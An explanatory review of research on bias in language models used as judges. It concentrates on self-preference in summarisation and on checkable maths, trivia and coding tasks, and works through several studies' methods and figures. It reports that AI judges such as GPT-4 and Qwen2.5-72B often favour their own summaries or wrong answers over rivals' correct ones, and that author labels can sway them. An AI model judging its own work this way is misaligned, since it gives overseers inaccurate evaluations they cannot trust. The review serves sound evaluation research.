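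Comparing how different judges treat the same answer can give very different results from the more obvious method of comparing how one judge treats different answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on models from four families. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measured favouritism towards a family. The obvious method measured how much more support a judge gave its own family than the other three. Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.004), but these results had a 0.95 correlation with the quality of each family's answers. When the researchers compared judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both scored 0.076. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. The obvious method had missed this bias because Yi's answers were weaker.

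Zarei and colleagues made this kind of comparison for summaries. One of their judges, GPT-OSS-120b, had also written some of the summaries, and they found that it showed no overall self-preference relative to the other judges.

### Family loyalty and shared taste

These methods go wrong when judges have biases beyond favouring themselves. Suppose A and B come from the same company and C doesn't, and the three models give these win rates:

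| Judge | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| B | 48% | 60% | 62% |
| C | 50% | 38% | 38% |

At least two explanations predict all nine win rates exactly. In the first, A and B write better answers than C by 0.4, and no model favours others in its family. A and B then have small self-preference biases of 0.1, and C has a large one of 0.9. In the second, all three write equally well and have the same self-preference bias of 0.5, but A and B also rate each other's answers 0.4 too high. If the second is true, anyone who assumes there is no family bias will wrongly conclude that A and B are nearly unbiased and C is badly biased.

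A fourth model from another company would expose this particular pattern, because C could then compare A with another outsider. Researchers can also add a term for family bias, as Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) do in *Play Favorites*, using human scores as the reference. They found that Claude and GPT judges favoured other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. But researchers can only add terms for biases they have thought of. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that handle images score one another's captions, then adjusted for how strict each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall. Every model favoured its own captions. InternVL2.5-8B, which had the strongest self-preference, also favoured captions from LLaVA-1.5-13B and Phi-3.5-Vision and marked down those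 from GPT-4o. Those models come from different developers, so grouping models by company wouldn't have predicted these preferences.

A judge's apparent preference for its own model family may also be a preference for familiar text. Awuni and colleagues calculated how predictable each answer was to each judge, and found that answers from the judge's own family were about twice as predictable per token. When they controlled for predictability, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the preference, because text that is easier to predict could also be better.

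A taste that every judge shares is worse, because adding judges will not expose it. If all judges add 0.4 to one model's answers, perhaps because it writes in a confident tone, their verdicts are the same as if those answers were 0.4 better. Awuni and colleagues assume that the four judges' departures from the average cancel out for each family, so their method counts any shared taste as quality. Ansari and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation.

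Tasks with known answers show that judges can share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Without an answer key, as in summarisation, those 51 items would have looked like the clearest cases because all nine judges agreed.

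Some methods aim to rank models from many judges' verdicts without any ground truth. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate a score for each model and, for each judge, how sharply its verdicts respond to differences in those scores. They prove that the verdicts identify both up to a choice of scale, which can be negative. This means that the predicted verdicts stay the same if the whole ranking is reversed and every judge is assumed to systematically prefer worse answers. The researchers exclude this possibility with the sensible assumption that every judge's responsiveness is positive. They also say that a judge's estimated reliability is relative to the learned ranking and doesn't measure correctness.

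### Three things "biased" can mean

So far, bias has meant a departure from true quality. Researchers also use the word for a departure from the preferences of a chosen group of people, or for a verdict's dependence on a feature that ought to be irrelevant. A judge can be biased in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a judge might pick its own summaries 70% of the time because they are longer, and a group of readers might do the same for the same reason. The judge is then unbiased relative to those readers, but biased in the third sense if someone has declared length irrelevant. Whether it departs from true quality depends on whether the extra length makes the summaries better.

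Bias can mean departure from true quality. If a fact about quality exists and nobody has found it, the judge's bias has a definite size, and "impossible to measure" means that verdicts alone can't reveal it. An experiment with readers might reveal it, if quality means helping them make good decisions.

If there is no fact about quality, the judge may have no definite bias to find. The fuller of the two accurate tram summaries scores 0.4 lower than the brief one with the editor's weights and 0.4 higher with the resident's. Suppose that a point on that scale equals one unit in the logistic model, and that the judge wrote the fuller summary and picks it on 70% of repeated runs. The quality difference and the bias then sum to 0.85, so the bias is 1.25 by the editor's weights and 0.45 by the resident's. The judge favours itself by both, though by different amounts. If it instead picks its own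 summary on only 55% of runs, the sum is 0.20, and the bias is 0.60 by the editor's weights and −0.20 by the resident's. If both sets of weights are defensible, there is no fact about whether this judge favours itself or is too hard on itself, so better measurement can't settle the question.

**Departure from a group of raters.** *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias as a systematic gap between a judge's confidence and people's preferences within some set of comparisons, such as those in which one answer comes from the judge's own family. Let $f$ be the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, and let $Y$ be 1 if a person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. The bias on a set $g$ is

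$$\max_I \left|\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y - f \mid g,\ f \in I\,\right] \right|$$

where $I$ runs over bands of confidence, such as 70% to 80%. If the judge is on average 75% confident in its own family's answers within that band, and people prefer them 60% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. The bias is the largest such gap in any band.

Evaluators can measure a judge's bias relative to a group's preferences even when no fact about quality exists, because the number of people in the group who prefer an answer is a fact. This is impossible only when evaluators can't reach the right people or can't afford enough ratings. But the bias depends on which group they choose. SummEval's experts marked down the summary with the manhole cover error much more than its crowd workers did, so a judge that matches the experts disagrees with the crowd workers.

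The measured gap between a judge and human raters also doesn't show why they differ. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that their method assumes people and judges share every bias except the judge's favouritism towards its own model or family. If a judge prefers long answers more strongly than people do, and also writes long answers, the method can report this real difference in preference for length as self-preference.

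Bias can mean dependence on an irrelevant feature. Under the definition in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a judge is unbiased if its average score stays the same when someone changes a text's surface but not its facts or logic. This definition also makes sense without a fact about quality. If a judge picks whichever tram summary comes first, each of its verdicts is defensible, but the order shouldn't have decided the choice.

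A preference cannot be split into quality and bias when nobody can change the suspected feature by itself. Presentation order and file names are easy to change, but even then an average can mislead. Popov gave each judge four documents that no language model had written. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored documents on average 0.10 points lower, out of 10, when the file name credited them to Claude than when it credited a rival model. But for single documents the difference ranged from 0.56 points lower to 0.75 points higher. The label affected the scores, even though the judge did not consistently favour its own name.

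This definition also needs someone to say which features are irrelevant. Few people would object to counting the file name as irrelevant, but wording is harder to classify. If a judge favours its own summaries for their phrasing, a researcher has to decide whether the phrasing is a mark of the author or part of the summaries' quality before calling the preference a bias.

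## What the summarisation experiments on self-preference found and left open

Two early studies looked for self-preference in summaries of news articles from the same two collections: XSUM, which pairs BBC stories with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs news stories with a few short highlights. Both studies found models favouring their own summaries, but neither measured quality well enough to show how much of this preference was bias.

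### Metrics that score a summary by its probability

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore. Unlike an LLM judge, these metrics don't output a verdict. Each uses a language model, such as BART, T5 or GPT-2, to calculate how probable a summary is. For a summary made of tokens $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(h_t \mid h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}, S)$$

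where $S$ is either the article (reference-free scoring) or a human-written summary of it (reference-based scoring).

Some self-preference is almost built into this formula. A model tends to write text that it rates as probable, so a metric that uses the same model will tend to score that text highly.

Liu and colleagues compared 20 such evaluators, whose underlying models also wrote summaries of 500 articles from each collection. Evaluators tended to give inflated scores to summaries from their own model, especially when the evaluator and the writer had the same size and training. The effect was strongest in reference-free scoring, probably because this repeats the calculation that produced the summary, whereas reference-based scoring replaces the article with a different text.

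The evaluators also responded to style and length. T5 evaluators trained on XSUM preferred summaries from a BART model trained on XSUM over those from an untrained T5, even for CNN/DailyMail articles. Most BART and GPT evaluators gave higher scores to longer summaries, and BART models wrote some of the longest.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) objected that the models in Liu and colleagues' study differed too much in ability for the study to control for quality. Human ratings in the SummEval data that the study used support this objection. Experts gave BART's summaries an average of 4.57 out of 5 and GPT-2's only 3.57, so an evaluator that prefers BART to GPT-2 may be right. But T5's summaries averaged 4.52, almost the same as BART's, and BART evaluators tended to favour BART while some T5 evaluators favoured T5. Both kinds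 of evaluator scored the same summaries, so quality can't explain both preferences.

The objection therefore matters more for the size of the bias than for its existence. The size is hard to judge from these results anyway, because Liu and colleagues rescaled each evaluator's scores so that its lowest-scoring writer got 0 and its highest got 1, which can make a small gap look the same as a large one. None of the evaluators' scores correlated strongly with human ratings, but they had too few rated summaries to draw a firm conclusion.

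### GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as writers and judges

Panickssery and colleagues used three chat models that were closer in ability: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Meta's small Llama-2-7b. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each collection, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. Each then judged its own summaries against those of the other models and the original human-written ones, without being told who wrote which.

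In the pairwise test, the judge received an article and two summaries and answered "1" or "2" to choose one. The researchers calculated its preference from the token probabilities and averaged the results over both orders of the summaries. A self-preference score of 0.5 means the judge had no overall preference for its own summaries.

| Judge | Score, XSUM | Score, CNN/DailyMail | Verdicts reversed by order swap, XSUM | Verdicts reversed by order swap, CNN/DailyMail |
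|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.912 | 23% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.431 | 58% | 52% |
| Llama 2 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 76% | 100% |

Only GPT-4 strongly favoured its own summaries on both datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 consistently chose the other model's summary in 33% of pairs and its own in 15%. Llama 2 mostly chose by position. A judge that always picks the first summary scores exactly 0.5 when its results are averaged over both orders.

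The researchers also had each judge rate summaries one at a time from 1 to 5. They calculated a self-preference score by dividing the judge's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for both its own and the rival's. On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.510 against GPT-3.5, 0.534 against Llama 2 and 0.596 against the human summaries. These scores aren't comparable with the pairwise ones, because a judge that rates its own summary 5 and the rival's 4 scores only 0.556, even if it would always choose its own in a direct comparison.

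GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both rated GPT-4's XSUM summaries highest, followed by GPT-3.5's, then Llama 2's, and then the human-written ones. GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4's summaries slightly above its own (0.496).

All three judges showed their strongest pairwise self-preference against the human summaries, and much of that preference was probably deserved. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators considered only 37% of XSUM's human summaries faithful to the article, compared with 97% of Instruct Davinci's. Each XSUM "summary" is the opening sentence of a BBC story, which the dataset removes from the article, so it can contain facts that the remaining text doesn't. If the overall scores in the table include these comparisons, as the paper's definition of self-preference suggests, they overstate how much the judges favoured their own summaries over other models'.

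### What the human check can bound

The first version of the paper had no human ratings of the summaries. It argued that the models must favour themselves, since the two self-preference scores for each pair of models added up to more than 1. As with Llama and gemma earlier, this doesn't show which judge is biased, or whether the two only differ in the kinds of summary they favour. The published version makes the stronger claim that each model must prefer itself on some of the same articles. That doesn't follow from average confidences. If one judge gives its own summary 0.9 on every article and the other gives its own 0.4, the scores add up to 1.3, but the second judge never prefers itself.

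The published version also added a human check. Twenty American annotators with humanities degrees made 900 comparisons between the models' summaries, with three people judging each pair. They preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries much more strongly than the annotators did, so the researchers concluded that its self-preference was disproportionate to the real difference in quality.

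But a human win rate of 57% doesn't necessarily mean a small quality gap. It can also mean that one model's summaries are usually better and the raters often miss it. Suppose GPT-4's summary is truly better on a share $q$ of articles, and each rater independently picks the better summary with probability $p$. The human win rate $h$ and the share of pairs $a$ on which two raters agree are then given by

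$$h - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2p-1)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad 2a - 1 = (2p-1)^2$$

If raters do better than chance, it follows that

$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2a-1}}$$

The same win rates fit very different values of $q$:

| Agreement between two raters | Articles on which GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 | Articles on which GPT-4 beats Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 63% |
| 80% | 59% | 67% |
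| 66% | 62% | 73% |
| 53.5% | 76% | 99% |

All three lower agreement rates are realistic. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement of about 80% on the easiest comparisons of summaries. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback on chatbot answers, puts agreement between people at 66%. The alpha of 0.07 that Zhang and colleagues found for overall preference between summaries would correspond to 53.5% agreement if raters had two equally popular options. Panickssery and colleagues had three judgments per pair, enough to calculate agreement, but didn't report it.

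GPT-4's score of 0.705 on XSUM could therefore reflect quality alone. Its 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail is harder to explain by quality alone, unless agreement was very low or GPT-4's advantage was larger on that collection. The reported win rates don't rule out a larger advantage there, because they combine the two collections. A combined rate of 63% could be 76% on CNN/DailyMail and 50% on XSUM.

This calculation assumes that one summary is better and that disagreement is error. If raters disagree because of taste, the comparison with GPT-4 fails for a different reason. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer GPT-4's style and 40% always prefer its rival's. GPT-4's human win rate is then 60%, but a judge that shares the majority's taste would choose GPT-4's summaries 100% of the time, even if it had no tendency to favour its own work.

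A single LLM judge behaves more like one reader than like a crowd. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that LLM judges matched their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time but agreed with other judges only 76% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other but lacked their variability, and therefore flipped 25% of its simulated preferences at random. The same flipping would lower the rate at which a judge picks its own summaries from 91% to about 71% without changing its underlying preferences.

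The sample was also small. With 300 judgments for each pair of models, the 95% interval around 57% runs from about 51% to 63% if the judgments are independent. But three people judged each pair of summaries, and if they always agreed, there would be only 100 independent judgments and the interval would run from 47% to 67%.

The human check supports the ranking of the three models and makes it less likely that quality explains all of GPT-4's self-preference on CNN/DailyMail, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that measuring unjustified self-preference requires controlling for quality with ground-truth annotation, and called their evidence "indirect". Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues later re-analysed the summarisation experiments with GPT-5 as the reference and found no excess self-preference (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026).

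### Training judges to recognise their own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues also hypothesised that a judge favours its own summaries because it recognises them. They tested self-recognition by showing a model two summaries and asking which one it had written. GPT-4 scored 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored close to 0.5.

These scores don't necessarily measure recognition of authorship. A model could answer "which did you write?" by picking the better summary. The strongest model would then seem to recognise itself well, and weaker models would fail when their summaries were paired with a stronger model's. The researchers found both patterns, and all three models were best at telling their summaries from the poor human ones. But in the pairwise test, GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, which fits less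 well because the annotators thought Llama 2's were worse.

To change self-recognition directly, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training each one further on summaries of 2, 10 or 500 articles to identify its own. They then tested recognition and preference on other articles. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random.

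The results for GPT-3.5, trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail, show the pattern most clearly:

| Training | Self-recognition score | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Pick its own summary (500 articles) | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |
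| Always answer "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Recognition and preference moved almost exactly together. The effect also carried over between collections. After training on XSUM, GPT-3.5 scored 0.738 for recognition and 0.750 for preference on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 followed this pattern less consistently. Training it on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles raised its recognition score on that collection from 0.505 to 0.592, but its preference score stayed at about 0.5.

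The researchers took the controls as evidence against simple confounders because the control models fell on the same line as the others. But the controls also suggest that a rule learned for one question may carry over to the other. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary made it reject its own summaries on both the recognition and preference questions, probably because they were usually shorter. It seems to have applied the same length rule to both. A rule could easily carry over because both prompts show an article and two summaries and require a bare "1" or "2".

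Recognition training may have taught GPT-3.5 to choose summaries with certain features of its own writing, whether it was asked which summary was its own or which it preferred. The correlation between its answers to the two questions on individual pairs (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.37 to 0.82 on CNN/DailyMail. The experiment shows that training a model to identify its own summaries can make it choose them, but not that a judge without this training prefers its own summaries because it recognises them.

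The researchers also considered whether the quality of models' own summaries might lead the models to recognise them, rather than the reverse. They had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals. Excluding runs in which fine-tuning had damaged the writing, the average preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries was 0.46. So fine-tuning hadn't raised the recognition scores by making the models better writers, but GPT-4 may still have recognised its own summaries by their quality before any fine-tuning.

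The experiment provides even less evidence about the size of the bias. The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4, the only judge with strong self-preference on both collections, and the preference scores still reflect both the quality of the summaries and the judge's bias. They wrote that the correlation did not prove their causal hypothesis, which they limited to a model's general ability to recognise itself rather than its recognition of a particular summary.

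Later studies found that self-recognition can depend on superficial features. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that the model lost most of its ability to tell its own writing from other AI models' writing when the texts were made equal in length. Panickssery and colleagues had suggested disguising text to test whether reducing recognition also reduces self-preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) did this by replacing words with synonyms, and both recognition and self-preference fell. But both rose when the judge paraphrased the text, and judges still favoured answers that matched their own beliefs after the stylistic cues were removed.

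*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference for outputs that a judge identified as its own, especially on coding tasks. That fits the hypothesis that judges favour outputs because they recognise them as their own, but it would also happen if judges tended to identify outputs they rated highly as their own.

### Swapping the author labels

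In another experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. They sometimes used the correct labels and sometimes swapped them, but kept the texts the same, as in Popov's file-name test. The scores below are for the judge's own summaries, whatever their labels.

| Judge and collection | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
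| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the authorship labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so that they favoured the summaries labelled as their own. This is the paper's clearest causal result, and it shows that telling a judge who wrote two summaries can change which one it chooses, even when the texts stay the same.

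The researchers saw no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, but the label may still have had some effect there. In the logistic model, the label's effect is half the difference between the two labelled conditions. For GPT-4, treating the scores as average probabilities, this is 0.87 on XSUM and 0.33 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4 already preferred its own CNN/DailyMail summaries so strongly that it would still have chosen them under a label effect of either size. The paper doesn't give error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller effect is real.

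Adding labels raised Llama 2's score sharply, and swapped labels had the same effect as correct ones. A preference for its own name can't explain this, because the swapped labels put that name on the rival's summary.

The correct labels barely changed GPT-4's score on XSUM, while the swapped ones lowered it by almost 0.4. We would expect this if GPT-4 already recognised its own summaries, since a correct label would add no information. But a judge that can't recognise its own writing could also show this pattern if false labels affected it more than true ones.

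A label that names a model also mixes authorship with reputation. GPT-4 might favour a summary labelled "GPT-4" because its training data describe GPT-4 as a strong model, and another model might do the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoided this problem by using the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". Ten judges rated sets of story elements from 1 to 7. The "own" label raised the average score by about 0.4 regardless of who had made the selection, so a label can affect scores without drawing on a model's reputation.

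Labelling outputs with their authors can reduce the self-preference that judges show on unlabelled outputs. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the authors' identities to their medical judges, self-preference fell by about 8%.

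## Testing judges where answers can be checked

The summarisation experiments lacked a good enough measure of quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing judges on maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where an answer key or a set of software tests determines which answers are correct. They could then count how often a judge picked its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. Applying the results to summaries requires a further argument, which is weaker than the experiment.

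### Eleven judges and seven rivals

The judges were 11 open models: five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, four models from Meta's Llama 3 series and two from Google's Gemma 2. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Using the same rivals for every judge matters because a judge's answers should win more often against weaker rivals.

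The answers came from three collections of tasks. MATH500 has 500 maths problems, and a program compares each final answer with the key. The researchers sampled 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice set covering many subjects. Each MBPP+ task is to write a short Python function, which counts as correct if it passes a set of tests.

The judge received both answers without their authors' names and output "A", "B" or "T" for a tie. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. If it chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other, the researchers counted the win. If it chose different winners, they recorded a tie.

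Accuracy and bias were measured using only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When both answers are wrong, the judge has no correct answer to pick. When both are correct, it can only prefer one for its style or presentation, and the answer key can't show whether that preference is justified.

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Self-preference is legitimate when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is the correct one. It is harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over the rival's correct one. For one judge and one rival, let $R$ be the number of pairs in which only the judge's answer is correct, and $W$ the number in which only the rival's is. If the judge picks its own answer in $r$ of the first group and $w$ of the second, then

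$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{r}{r + w}, \qquad \text{harmful rate} = \frac{w}{W}$$

Chen and colleagues calculated both figures for each of the seven rivals and averaged each figure across them. Both can be high at once because they have different denominators. The legitimate share is a fraction of all the cases where the judge picked itself, while the harmful rate is a fraction of only the cases where it should not have picked itself.

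Suppose two judges each see 200 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written by the judge and the other by a rival. Only the judge's own answer is correct in 190 pairs, and only the rival's is correct in the other 10. The first judge reads carefully, and the second always picks its own answer.

| | Careful judge | Judge that always picks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Picks its own correct answer (of 190) | 180 | 190 |
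| Picks its own wrong answer (of 10) | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate share | 99% | 95% |
| Harmful rate | 20% | 100% |
| Judging accuracy | 94% | 95% |

The second judge ignores quality completely, but 95% of its self-preference is legitimate and it is slightly more accurate than the careful judge. This is because it is good at maths and its answers are compared with a weak model's. Only the harmful rate shows that it ignores quality.

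### Strong models and their own mistakes

Across the 11 judges, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Better solvers also picked their own answers more often. On MATH500, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference was legitimate, as was 95.2% of Llama-3.3-70B's. On the other two tasks, both models' figures were between 81% and 89%. Chen and colleagues concluded that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better.

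That conclusion needs some caution because the judge was always comparing its own answer with another. If every judge always picked its own answer, better solvers would still have higher judging accuracy and a higher legitimate share, like the second judge in the table.

The harmful rates suggest that this is part of what happened. When only the rival was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500, 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. The 86% averages seven rates: 100% against each of the five weaker rivals, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Every correct verdict Qwen2.5-72B gave against those five was therefore in favour of its own answer. Its judging accuracy against them was 92% to 99%, but a judge that always picked itself would have done at least as well.

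However, the 100% rates come from very few problems. Against Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B judged 98.8% of at most 500 pairs correctly, so it made at most six mistakes of any kind. The average gives each rival equal weight, so the few problems on which a weak rival was right count as much as all the cases involving GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues also report that stronger models have higher harmful rates. This is clearest within the Qwen family on MATH500, where the rate rises from about 57% for the two smallest models to 86% for the largest. But Llama-3.3-70B's rate was only 34%, lower than any Qwen model's, and the trend was weak for programming. The figures for the smallest Qwen judge are also inconsistent. It reportedly picked its own answer over GPT-4o's in 1.2% of 500 comparisons, or six, but a harmful rate of 36.3% against GPT-4o would require at least 29 such choices.

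A high harmful rate can have causes other than favouritism. A model usually writes a wrong answer because its reasoning led there, and the same reasoning may lead it to reject the correct answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues later attributed much of the measured effect to general judging error of this kind. Lucky guesses can also raise the rate. The prompt for the MMLU questions told models to guess if they were unsure, so a weak rival could choose the right letter and explain it badly. That answer matches the key, but a judge that reads the explanation has some reason to doubt it.

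Later studies found similar patterns in newer models. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately than the smaller Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurately when its own answer was wrong. *Verification Mirage* (2026) asked models to check their own and other models' answers to questions about medical images. The models' tendency to accept their own answers more readily was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. General leniency can't explain this, since a lenient checker would also accept other models' wrong answers. But a model may find its own mistakes especially hard to see, without favouring them because they are its own.

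### Reasoning before the verdict

In the main experiment, the judges had to give a verdict immediately. Chen and colleagues also let five of them write out their reasoning first. They then tested five reasoning models, which write much longer reasoning. DeepSeek had built these from Llama and Qwen models of the same sizes. The table gives the harmful rates on MATH500.

| Judge | Immediate verdict | Short reasoning | DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size |
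|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 23% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% | 21% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% | 56% | 35% |

The reductions were smaller on MMLU, where Qwen2.5-32B's rate fell from 76% to 57% with short reasoning and its DeepSeek counterpart's rate was 56%. On programming, Qwen2.5-32B's rate fell from 50% to 30% with short reasoning, and its DeepSeek counterpart's rate was 5%.

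Only the first two columns compare the same model judging the same answers. The DeepSeek models judged their own answers, which contained different mistakes, so their lower rates can't be attributed to longer reasoning alone. The harmful rate also falls when a judge switches from its own wrong answer to a tie, which is better but still incorrect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, however, found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference when judges checked whether answers had followed simple instructions.

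If reasoning helps a judge mainly by letting it recalculate the answer, it should help most on tasks where there is something to calculate. The smaller reductions on MMLU fit this explanation. A judge comparing two accurate summaries of the tram article can reason at length about cost and route, but it can't calculate which summary readers need.

### From mathematics to summaries

Chen and colleagues argue that their findings probably extend to subjective tasks. Their main argument has three steps:

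1. Self-preference has causes inside the model, such as a tendency to favour familiar wording or habits learned in training.
2. These causes are present whether or not the task has an answer key.
3. So a judge that favours its own answers in mathematics will probably favour its own summaries.

They add that many subjective tasks have parts that can be checked. Judging a persuasive essay, for example, includes checking its factual claims, and a judge that overlooks its own errors in mathematics may also overlook its own factual errors in an essay.

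The main objection is that the researchers deliberately removed taste from the experiment by leaving out pairs in which both answers were correct, since only style could separate them. Most pairs of summaries by capable models are like the two tram summaries, with nothing wrong in either. The argument depends on how judges treat such pairs, but the experiment only tested them on pairs with a wrong answer.

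Figures from mathematics could be too low or too high for summaries, even if the same cause operates in both. Suppose the bias in the logistic model from earlier is 0.5. If the judge's own answer is much better, with a quality gap of 3, the bias raises the probability that the judge picks it from 95% to 97%. If the two answers are equally good, the bias raises that probability from 50% to 62%. A bias that hardly matters in mathematics could therefore decide many comparisons of summaries. But part of the harmful rate in mathematics may come from judges repeating their own faulty reasoning, which they can't do when the summaries are accurate.

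The first step of the argument also implies that a judge with a strong bias on one task should have a strong bias on others. Chen and colleagues' results support this only partly. The rankings of the 11 judges by harmful rate have a correlation of 0.53 between MATH500 and MMLU, but about −0.02 between MATH500 and MBPP+. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest rate on MATH500 and the second-highest on MBPP+. Some of this must be noise, because some of the rates depend on so few problems. Still, if results from mathematics don't carry over to programming, it's hard to be confident that they carry over to summaries.

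A judge's preferences can also vary between aspects of the same summary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had five models score their own summaries, one another's and human-written ones. All five favoured the human summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but on coherence and conciseness their preference shifted partly towards the models' summaries. Testing only whether these judges assess facts correctly would not have revealed how they score the writing.

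### Planting errors in summaries

Researchers can make part of the summarisation task checkable instead of extrapolating from mathematics. One way is to copy an accurate summary and add a mistake. If the copy says that the tram line will open in 2029 instead of 2031, it is worse than the original for both the editor and the resident, because the texts are otherwise identical. A judge that prefers the copy has made an error.

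Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, planted eight kinds of error in news summaries. Four affected the writing, such as misspellings and wrong tenses, and four affected the content, such as swapped names and reversed meanings. They had GPT-4o insert a fixed number of errors and list the words it had changed, then checked about 20 pairs of each kind by hand. Two small models trained as judges, Themis and Prometheus, scored the summaries from 1 to 5. Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with a swapped name or a reversed meaning, a 4 to those with a wrong tense, and a 3 to the rest, including those with a wrong number or date. Prometheus typically gave a 1 to summaries with a swapped name or a reversed meaning and a 4 to most of the others.

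These scores don't show how often the judges missed an error, because Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the score had changed. They wanted to trace how an error changes a judge's internal calculations. Planted errors also show which summary is better, but not how much better. Themis lowered the score more for a wrong name than for a wrong date, but a reader planning a journey might consider the wrong date worse.

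The method works poorly for style and for the choice of facts. Vasava and Jiang left out stylistic changes because these alter many words at once and are hard to separate from changes in meaning. Omissions are difficult because a summary has to leave out most of the article, so evaluators must decide which facts were essential before they can count an omission as an error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests judges on medical, legal and other answers, includes a clearer case. One of its planted errors deletes an essential limiting condition, such as a warning about who should not take a drug, and almost everyone would agree that this makes the answer worse.

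Adding an error to an answer also changes its wording, if only slightly. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) avoids this in tests of answers based on source documents by changing the documents instead. A model picks one fact that the answer depends on and rewrites every passage that mentions it, so that a faithful answer would have to be different. In the tram example, the evaluator would change the date in the article to 2029, which makes the summary wrong without changing its wording. A judge's taste in wording therefore can't explain any change in the score.

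An evaluator could test for self-preference by planting the same errors in the judge's own summaries and in another model's, then comparing how often the judge misses them in each. This test wouldn't show which of two accurate summaries the judge should prefer.

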